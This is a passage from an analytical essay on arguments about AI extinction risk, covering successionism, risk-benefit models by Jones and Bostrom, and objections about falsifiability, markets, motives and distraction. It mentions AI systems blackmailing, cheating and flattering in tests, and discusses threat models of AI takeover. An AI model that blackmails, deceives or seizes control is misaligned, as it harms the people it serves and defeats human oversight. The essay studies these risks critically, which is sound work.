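Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could achieve their goal only by force or trickery. This is a serious objection to anyone who would welcome an AI takeover, but it doesn't directly refute Shiller or Sutton, who both want change to be voluntary.

However, voluntary extinction would be extremely difficult because practically everyone would have to agree, and so would their children. If 99% of people decided to have no children, the other 1% could repopulate the Earth within a few centuries. Shiller thinks people may have a right to have children, and as long as they have that right, humanity will probably continue. Mowshowitz asks in *The Crux List* whether human extinction would be a catastrophe if it were voluntary, or slow and pleasant. A person could answer no and still think it would be a catastrophe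 for an AI to kill eight billion people who wanted to live.

Many people would also simply side with humanity. Shiller compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. A bias in favour of one's own species is usually called *speciesism*. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". The same argument may also favour the successors, since their lives would be valuable to them.

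A person can be loyal to humanity without believing that humans are worth more than AIs. A mother may save her own child from a fire before two strangers without believing that her child is worth more than they are. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity. He imagined benevolent aliens who had concluded that the world would be better without us, and thought that a human who resisted them would not be making a moral mistake.

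Refusing to be replaced also differs from racism in an important way, because a racist wrongs people who exist. If we never create the artificial creatures, nobody will exist who could complain that we left them out. Shiller could reply that the victims of climate change would not have existed under a better policy, and we still think their suffering counts. But those victims do suffer, and a future in which humans go on living reasonably good lives has no comparable victims. Once conscious AI systems exist, they may have strong claims on us, and loyalty to humanity would not justify mistreating them.

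### Whether the successors would have experiences

Replacement would be a terrible mistake if the successors felt nothing, even if they composed music and discussed their childhoods. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create conscious machines, though he sketches a reason to expect it. If artificial parts can do the work of neurons, a machine built from them should be able to act just as we do, and we would have considerable reason to think that it has experiences too. He acknowledges that this is debatable, and he calls the view that we could never know whether a machine has a mind "very reasonable".

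Doubt about whether the machines would be conscious is an especially strong objection to replacing humanity, because we couldn't reverse it. If we died out and the machines turned out not to be conscious, we would have given up everything for nothing, which is a worse mistake than delaying a better future by waiting. Shiller mentions a stronger thesis in a footnote, and considers it about as plausible: that we should replace all animal life too. The mistake would then be even worse, because there might be no experience left on Earth.

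What AIs say about themselves might not help us tell whether they are conscious. Kulveit points out that some people have already become emotionally dependent on chatbots based on GPT-4o and campaigned for AI rights. A more capable AI could be far more persuasive without being any more conscious.

Consciousness in AI successors would not be enough to make replacing humanity acceptable, because a conscious AI could be miserable and its owner could copy it a million times. This might not matter to someone who values complexity or intelligence for its own sake, but it matters for Faggella's and Shiller's arguments, which both appeal to the good experiences that successors would have.

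### Why a takeover might not produce these successors

Premises 1 and 2 assume that we get the creatures we set out to make. Shiller imagines them as caring, wise and emotionally stable because people designed them to be. In the standard argument for extinction risk, people fail to give an AI the goals they want, and it takes over. Nothing in Shiller's paper suggests that this outcome would be good. A supporter of his view should worry about such a takeover as much as anyone, because it could kill us and prevent the better future the supporter hopes for.

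Kulveit accuses many successionists of switching between a modest claim and an ambitious one. Evidence for the modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, does not support the ambitious claim, that the succession we would get if we did nothing would be good.

Faggella told Sutner and Ajao that humanity will probably fade out soon after AGI arrives. He doesn't think we will have much control over how this happens, although we could try for "a nice way of bowing out". If he is right about our lack of control, we have less reason to expect that the successor will be worthy.

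Unless successionists would welcome any successor, they need to know what the AI would be like, so their view still depends partly on the factual dispute. They could argue that any sufficiently intelligent system would be conscious or would come to value good things. But that is a prediction about minds, and it faces the same difficulties as the hope that intelligence brings moral goodness.

### The end of humanity as good in itself

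Some people think human extinction would be good whatever came afterwards. The philosopher David Benatar defends *antinatalism*, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. He argues that pain and pleasure are asymmetric, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. A person who never exists therefore avoids pain, which is good, and misses pleasure, which isn't bad. Benatar concludes that never existing is always better, however happy the life would have been.

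This implies that a blissful life with a single pinprick would be worse than no life, which most people find hard to believe. One can also question the asymmetry. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to benefit, it is not obvious why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when nobody exists to miss it.

*Negative utilitarianism* holds that what matters morally is reducing suffering. In its simplest form, it implies that we should destroy the world if we could do so painlessly. Critics usually consider this a decisive objection. Some negative utilitarians reply that any real attempt would probably cause more suffering than it prevented.

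Neither view gives much support to an AI takeover. Benatar wants people to stop having children, but he thinks death harms those already alive. Both views also give reasons to oppose successors that can suffer. If a superintelligence filled the galaxy with conscious minds, an antinatalist should regard that as much worse than humanity. Either view could support replacement only by an AI that prevents suffering without creating more.

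### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit mainly asks why successionism appeals to people, whether or not it is true. He begins with the discomfort of AI developers, many of whom know the arguments for extinction risk but also want to think of themselves as good people. Other people grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or don't want to end up on the losing side of history. These feelings also clash with a belief that has served us well for centuries, that technological progress makes life better.

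An idea that removes this tension is likely to spread. Successionism removes it by presenting the end of humanity as an achievement and the people who build AI as heroes. Kulveit thinks such an ideology can arise without anyone designing it, because people recombine familiar ideas, such as that prejudice is wrong and that parents take pride in their children, and the most comforting combinations survive. AI systems may also spread some of these ideas when they talk to users about consciousness or partnership with humans.

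This account is plausible, although Kulveit supports it with quotations rather than measurements of how people change their minds. It doesn't show that successionism is false, a question he says he is setting aside. A belief can be both comforting and true, as when a patient believes a doctor who says that a lump is harmless. Shiller gives the same type of explanation for the opposing view, suggesting that we resist his conclusion because we are "creatures attached to their own existence". This also leaves open whether his conclusion is correct.

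Explaining why people hold a view can still change how much weight we give their opinions. If AI developers become successionists mainly because the view comforts them, its popularity among them is little evidence for it. Their arguments need as much scrutiny as they would otherwise.

### How common the view is

In the 2023 AIMS survey of Americans' attitudes to AI, 10% of respondents said that the universe would be better without humans. This is a poor measure of successionism. A person might agree because of what humans have done to other animals, without wanting AI to replace us. Someone who likes humans but would accept humanity's replacement by something better might disagree. People who agree also don't necessarily want anyone to act on that view.

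More recent polls suggest indirectly that most Americans would oppose replacement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that Silicon Valley imagines, and according to Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026), they did not find these supposed utopias desirable. Worry about survival and a wish for control are hard to reconcile with successionism, but neither is the same as rejecting a gradual, voluntary replacement by happier beings.

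We know even less about what the people who build AI think. Vox says successionism "is not a fringe view" and reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium. But those who attended didn't necessarily hold the view. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool. Teslo has heard people in San Francisco say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed, but her impression is that the view isn't common.

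Handover seems to have more support. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it. This figure doesn't measure how many would accept extinction, since people who favour handover generally want humans to survive.

In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. He may have meant that, but he didn't say in that sentence what should happen to humans afterwards.

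## The view that the benefits are worth the risk

A person could accept that AI might kill everyone, regard that as a terrible loss, and still want to build advanced AI. Without it, people will go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. AI might also end poverty, or protect us from other catastrophes such as war and engineered diseases.

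People who hold this view have to say how large a risk the benefits could justify, and two writers have tried to calculate it.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year we use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. To compare the gain with the danger, he values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of use is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. This is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worth the risk at first.

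As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones's rule is to stop when

v(c) = g/δ

Here c is consumption per person, v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by c, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. In this example g/δ is 10, so we should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on the *curvature of utility*, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure it with a number called γ. If we set today's consumption at 1, two of Jones's cases work out as follows:

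- **γ = 1.** Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Then v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is about 33%.
- **γ = 2.** Well-being has an upper limit. Then v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's level. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

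If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from another year is 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so we should never start. Jones says he made up both figures. His results show how much the acceptable level of risk depends on assumptions that few people in the debate state, but we can't use his results to set that level.

### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. If the AI doesn't kill everyone at the start, it is safe from then on. With γ = 2 and his other assumptions, total welfare is

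7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate from ordinary causes, and the 0.01 reflects a mild preference for the present over the future. Without AI, Jones assumes a death rate of 1% and growth of 2%, which gives 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, growth of 10% raises the total to 341.7. Since extinction counts as zero, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

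If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the total rises to 458 and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%. The table gives this limit for other cases, including one in which AI makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
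| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, an average person today already has six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that money could bring, so even infinite wealth would add little. This limit doesn't apply to longer life. If Jones is right about curvature, making everyone rich is a weak reason to risk extinction with AI, and curing diseases is a much stronger one. Poor people may reasonably disagree about the value of wealth, since extra consumption would do far more for them.

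### Bostrom on when to launch

The main benefit Bostrom considers is longer life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately rather than never increases our life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

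This result doesn't depend much on optimism about medicine. If a safe superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would still be 77%. The result depends much more on the assumption that 1,400 years are 35 times as good as 40. Someone who thought them only twice as good would accept a risk of at most 50%. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once, and he tries a version in which extra years lose some of their value, which makes the waits somewhat longer.

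We could also build advanced AI later, since safety research may reduce the risk while we wait. The table shows the optimal wait in Bostrom's basic model, which depends on the risk today and the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
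| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year would reduce it to 18%, but in the model 2.5% of people would die in that year. The two effects nearly cancel, so the best wait is short.

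Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is about three times the real one. He gets it by dividing 1 by 40, as if people were equally likely to die at any age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. Putting 0.8% into his formula lengthens the best wait in this case from 8 months to about 11 years. The correct wait is probably a little shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, his basic model seems to considerably overstate the harm of waiting.

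In a more detailed version of the analysis, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. He advises reaching that point quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

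### Whether future generations count

All of Bostrom's calculations take a *person-affecting* view, counting only the interests of people now alive. An *impersonal* view also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom's choice is surprising because his earlier work did much to persuade people that the long-term future matters enormously. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites one of his older estimates, that ten million billion people could live on Earth in the future.

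The choice of aim greatly affects how long it is best to wait. If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, but our only aim is for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting. The only reason not to wait is the chance that something else wipes us out first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%.

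An impersonal view doesn't always call for a long wait, since other dangers may be great or safety research slow. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers that risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer. However, Jones is comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could build a safer AI fifty years later, most of those generations would live longer anyway, and the argument for accepting a 91% risk would no longer hold.

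In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He argued that these wishes should count even on a person-affecting view, and that Bostrom leaves most of them out. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. Another critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. In that exchange, Bostrom pointed out that voters and governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

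It is hard to know how strongly people alive today care about future generations. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly about extinction did not find it uniquely bad. But most people would surely be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if nobody now alive would suffer much. This suggests that many of us care whether there are future people (leaving aside whether AI successors could take their place), though perhaps not as much as we care about our own parents and children.

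### A small chance of losing everything

Suppose a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That is an average of 8,000 deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If we also count ten million billion future people, the average rises to 10 billion. With numbers this large, almost any chance of extinction outweighs almost any ordinary benefit, and we could hardly justify even crossing the street. Häggström gives such calculations serious weight but won't treat them as decisive.

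Häggström borrows a more practical idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the *Faust parameter*, which is the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson sets his at 2%, partly because he hopes AI would save us from other threats. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he thinks the actual risk is a double-digit percentage, well above what he would accept. At that level, we don't need to solve the puzzles about tiny probabilities.

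A Faust parameter has to cover the whole development of AI. If companies accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that the risk of extinction is worse, since in the other case 90% survive and can rebuild. Jones accepts that this could justify more caution than his figures do.

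### Who may take the risk

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks your permission to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the driver, you and your family. AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest on who makes the choice and who bears the risk. A patient chooses for herself, and if the operation fails, only she dies. With superintelligence, a few people would be choosing for everyone, including healthy children who could expect to live for another seventy years. Bostrom replies that we can study the consequences of a choice regardless of who ought to make it. That is true, but a good result for the average person wouldn't give a company the right to impose the risk on everyone.

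Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because one person could veto any large project. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström instead asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey evidence.

Someone dying of cancer could object that she never consented to a delay either. She has a point, but a company that launches a deadly AI kills people who would otherwise have lived, while a government that delays AI fails to save people from a disease it didn't cause. Most of us think killing is harder to justify. We also think that letting people die can be wrong, so a long delay would still need a good reason.

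### Delay and the people who die waiting

The obvious reply to this view is that we could get most of the benefits later at lower risk. AI could presumably cure the same diseases in 2032 that it could cure in 2030. Jones leaves this possibility out of his models and accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effects such a delay might have. In its original scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. In the alternative, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and resumes development a year late. Because its computing power quadruples every year, it then needs only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to progress at the original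 speed, and can use the rest for safety. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

These numbers are encouraging, but Gan took many of them from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If the research is much less productive than Gan assumes, keeping risk within the same limit could require years of delay. The 13% also leaves out anyone who dies for lack of a cure.

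If a safe superintelligence would prevent every death, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million deaths, roughly as many as we would expect from a 0.8% chance of extinction. So, counting only people now alive, a year's delay saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. That seems achievable if the risk is 20%, but it is nearly impossible if the risk is already below 1%.

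An average doesn't reflect how much a delay matters to someone with a year to live. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from faster AI development and the least to lose, so the best delay would be shorter if priority went to the worst off. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example if less careful developers carried on or a temporary halt became permanent.

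In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nevertheless wants AI companies to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the odds depend on how people build AI, so he rejects comparing it to a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because of the benefits.

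The harm from waiting also depends on how much medical progress requires superintelligence. If weaker, safer AI could deliver many of the cures, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

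## Objections to the reasoning and to the priority it is given

Some critics object to the argument for extinction risk without saying which step is false. For example, they say that nobody could test the conclusion, or that the people who warn of the risk have something to gain. Others accept that the risk might be real but think it gets attention that AI's present harms deserve more.

### Whether anyone could test the claim

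A claim is *unfalsifiable* if no possible observation would count against it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for his investment firm a16z, Andreessen asks what would falsify the hypothesis that AI will kill us, and how we would know we were entering a danger zone. He complains that the main answer he gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge in more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They want a theory that makes predictions about the AI we already have, and they agree that demanding an example of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable.

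Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AI alien drives, citing cases of blackmail, cheating and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do these things too, so the cases better fit the theory that AI has humanlike drives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's good behavior is little evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The cookies are compatible with such a plan, they argue, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

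The comparison works partly because we have long experience of coworkers and know that very few are poisoners. We have no experience of superintelligence, so we can't assume that hostile superintelligences would be just as rare. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory can't gain support from bad behaviour without losing some from good behaviour. By the rules of probability, if seeing blackmail makes a theory more likely, not seeing it must make the theory at least slightly less likely. Blackmail has nearly disappeared from Anthropic's tests, and this should count a little against the theory of alien drives.

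Barnett and colleagues also think the theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and they point out that we rarely, if ever, do. This is a different criticism, because if the theory makes that prediction, we can test it, and so far it has done badly. They could reply that the natural version of the theory has failed and that only a vaguer, untestable version is left.

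Sceptics' predictions can be just as hard to test. Suppose two people agree about everything AI will do until it is strong enough to defeat us, and disagree only about what it will do then. No earlier observation can settle their dispute, so predicting safety is no more scientific than predicting doom. It is easier to test the predictions of people who fear extinction against those of someone who expects AI to remain a passive tool.

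We also have to make decisions about some dangers that we can't test directly. No one can test how many people would survive a nuclear war, but RAND's researchers could estimate the number from things they could check. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a 95% probability of doom that rests mostly on theory, but not to put the probability near zero.

### The record of past predictions

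Andreessen argues that important new technologies, from electric lighting to the internet, have always caused a moral panic. He likens people who fear extinction to past apocalypse cults. He accepts that many technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, discusses this use of the outside view in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares (2025). He thinks that when someone announces a catastrophe that would change everything, most of us wait for firmer evidence, and he admits to doing so about falling sperm counts. This habit has saved us from many mistakes. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a serious global response would have done far more harm. But the same habit left countries unprepared for COVID, when the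 media still called a pandemic "speculative" after the virus had escaped every plausible attempt at containment.

Alexander doesn't offer a simple rule for telling these cases apart. He puts his own probability of doom below 25% and thinks AI deserves more concern than sperm counts do.

The record of failed extinction predictions is also less informative than it looks, because if one had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Any list of such predictions will therefore contain only failures. It is also unclear which past predictions we should compare with the prediction that AI will cause extinction. Religious prophecies of the end of the world have all failed, but many predictions that computers would beat us at some task have come true, often later than expected. The outside view gives us a reason to start with a low probability, but we still have to look at the details of the case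 for AI risk.

### What financial markets expect

If extinction were likely soon, investors might be expected to notice. In 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for signs of this in *real interest rates*, which are interest rates after inflation. In the standard economic model, the rate is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is the curvature of utility from Jones's model. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then have to offer savers a higher rate. An AI that makes us rich and an AI that kills us should therefore both raise interest rates.

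Chow and his co-authors found that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Low interest rates are better evidence against some forecasts than others. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is about 6.7% a year, which should add almost seven percentage points to the interest rate, an increase that would be hard to miss. A 10% chance spread over thirty years is only about 0.35% a year, and other influences on interest rates could easily hide an extra third of a percentage point. Low rates are therefore compatible with a risk that most people would consider terrible.

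The link between AI and interest rates may also be weaker than the model implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, if growth brings cures that nobody can buy today, people may want to save up for them, which would push rates down. It is also hard to profit from predicting extinction, because an investor who bets on higher rates gains only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money.

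Markets can also be slow to react to a disaster. US share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan. Investors do pay attention to AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study by Andrews and Farboodi that found that new AI releases clearly affected financial markets. But investors who react to a new model aren't necessarily judging the chance of extinction well.

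### Long chains of theory and the case of corporations

Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares's method resembles theology because it supports claims about ultrapowerful beings with long chains of abstract reasoning. Many good forecasters share this distrust of long theoretical arguments. Each step can introduce a mistake, and there are no experiments to reveal it.

Alexander considers a version of this objection reasonable. Smarter-than-human AI might take a long time to arrive, then a long time to spread through the economy, and longer still to overcome the advantages humans start with, so the danger might be a century away. He replies that it is hard to choose probabilities for these delays that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome within a decade.

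Optimists also rely on chains of reasoning. In the podcast interviews that *Why They Disagree* analyses, pessimistic conclusions about AI rest on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. That difference is too small to justify trusting one side much more than the other, especially as the pessimists may have felt they had to explain themselves more fully.

Grace tests the basic argument by applying it to corporations. A large corporation pursues goals and can do many things that no individual human can. Nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals that humanity would want, and a company that cares only about revenue could gain influence and use it to harm society. By the argument's reasoning, corporations should take control of the future and ruin it. They cause problems, but few people expect them to destroy the world.

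Corporations differ from AI in some obvious ways. They consist of people, who can refuse orders, report crimes or resign, and who would die along with everyone else. A corporation also can't copy its best employee a million times. Grace argues that if such differences keep us safe from corporations, proponents of the argument about AI have to mention them and show that AI lacks the same protection. Her analogy shows that the argument is missing premises, which proponents can try to supply.

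The analogy may also become less reassuring over time. Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft as an example of something too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and they expect AI to go through a similar stage in which we can correct its faults. But Microsoft's employees do much to restrain it, and a company that replaced them with AI would lose that restraint. Even some companies run by people have seized enormous power, such as the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India.

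### The motives of people who warn about AI

Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to two groups that supported Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" supported the ban because they made money selling alcohol illegally. He thinks some AI companies are bootleggers who want regulations to keep out competitors. He also says AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that some developers talk about danger to make their own work seem more important.

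A 2023 editorial in *Nature* suggests a different commercial motive, claiming that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine attracts investment and *weakens* the case for regulation. The two accounts largely conflict, although fear of AI could conceivably encourage some rules and discourage others. Accusations of this kind need evidence, because it is easy to invent a selfish motive for almost any opinion.

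Some evidence counts against the claim that warnings about AI are motivated by profit. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to profit from fear would have little reason to suppress such warnings. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely, which is hard to explain as a way of making money.

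Sceptics have interests too, since Andreessen invests in technology companies and Barnett and colleagues run one. Alexander adds a psychological explanation, that people dismiss the risk because it would be inconvenient if it were true. He then imagines a sceptic explaining Alexander's own belief by saying that he learned about AI in his twenties, when he needed a crusade.

Andreessen himself says that it "isn't sufficient" to question people's motives and that we should consider their arguments. We can check an argument from public evidence without knowing who pays the person making it. Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. METR based much of its estimate of Anthropic's progress on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers have good reason to ask what METR and Anthropic might each gain. A consensus among AI safety researchers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because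 people who find the argument for extinction risk unconvincing are less likely to enter the field. The same kind of selection weakens a consensus among people who have chosen to build AI.

### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the complaint that extinction distracts us from present harms as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation. It also leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
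2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

They reject premise 1 mainly because they find no good evidence that talk of existential risk *causes* these effects. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

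Swoboda and colleagues also doubt premise 2, because attention to one danger doesn't have to reduce attention to another. They accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased text from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so funding one aim could leave less money for the other.

Newsom's bills show that present harms received attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. An experiment can answer that type of question, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

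The experiment had four randomly assigned groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, on a different topic for each group: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

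| Study (2024) | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (February) | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| 2 (May) | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood +0.36 and impact −0.42 on 10-point scales |
| 3 (June) | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 on a 5-point scale; likelihood +0.07 and impact +0.11 on 10-point scales |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested, only the increase in Study 1 was statistically significant. The fall in perceived impact in Study 2, the only result that fits the Distraction Argument, was very nearly significant but did not recur in the larger Study 3. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential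 ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Participants also didn't have to divide a budget between the two kinds of risk, as governments and charities do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

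The Distraction Argument is about priorities, so it doesn't depend on the risk of extinction being low. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, but another million dollars of safety research would do nothing to reduce it. The money would then be better spent on helping victims of deepfakes. Someone who makes this argument has to compare what the money would achieve in each area, not only show that present harms are real.

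### The Argument from Human Frailty

Other critics say we should worry about foolish or malicious people rather than rogue machines. "Frailty" here includes ignorance and carelessness as well as bad intentions, and organisations can have it as well as individuals. Slightly simplified, Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction is:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
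2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. We already have other good reasons to reduce them.
4. If we can reduce the risk in this way, and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.
5. Therefore, there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues think the argument fails mainly at premise 4. We could work on both problems, and we may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which human weaknesses matter most.

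They also question premise 1. Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly, and others could still combine their work into something dangerous. A defender could say that combining the work without enough care was itself human frailty. But if every bad outcome counts as human frailty, premise 1 becomes trivially true, and "reduce human frailty" is no longer useful advice.

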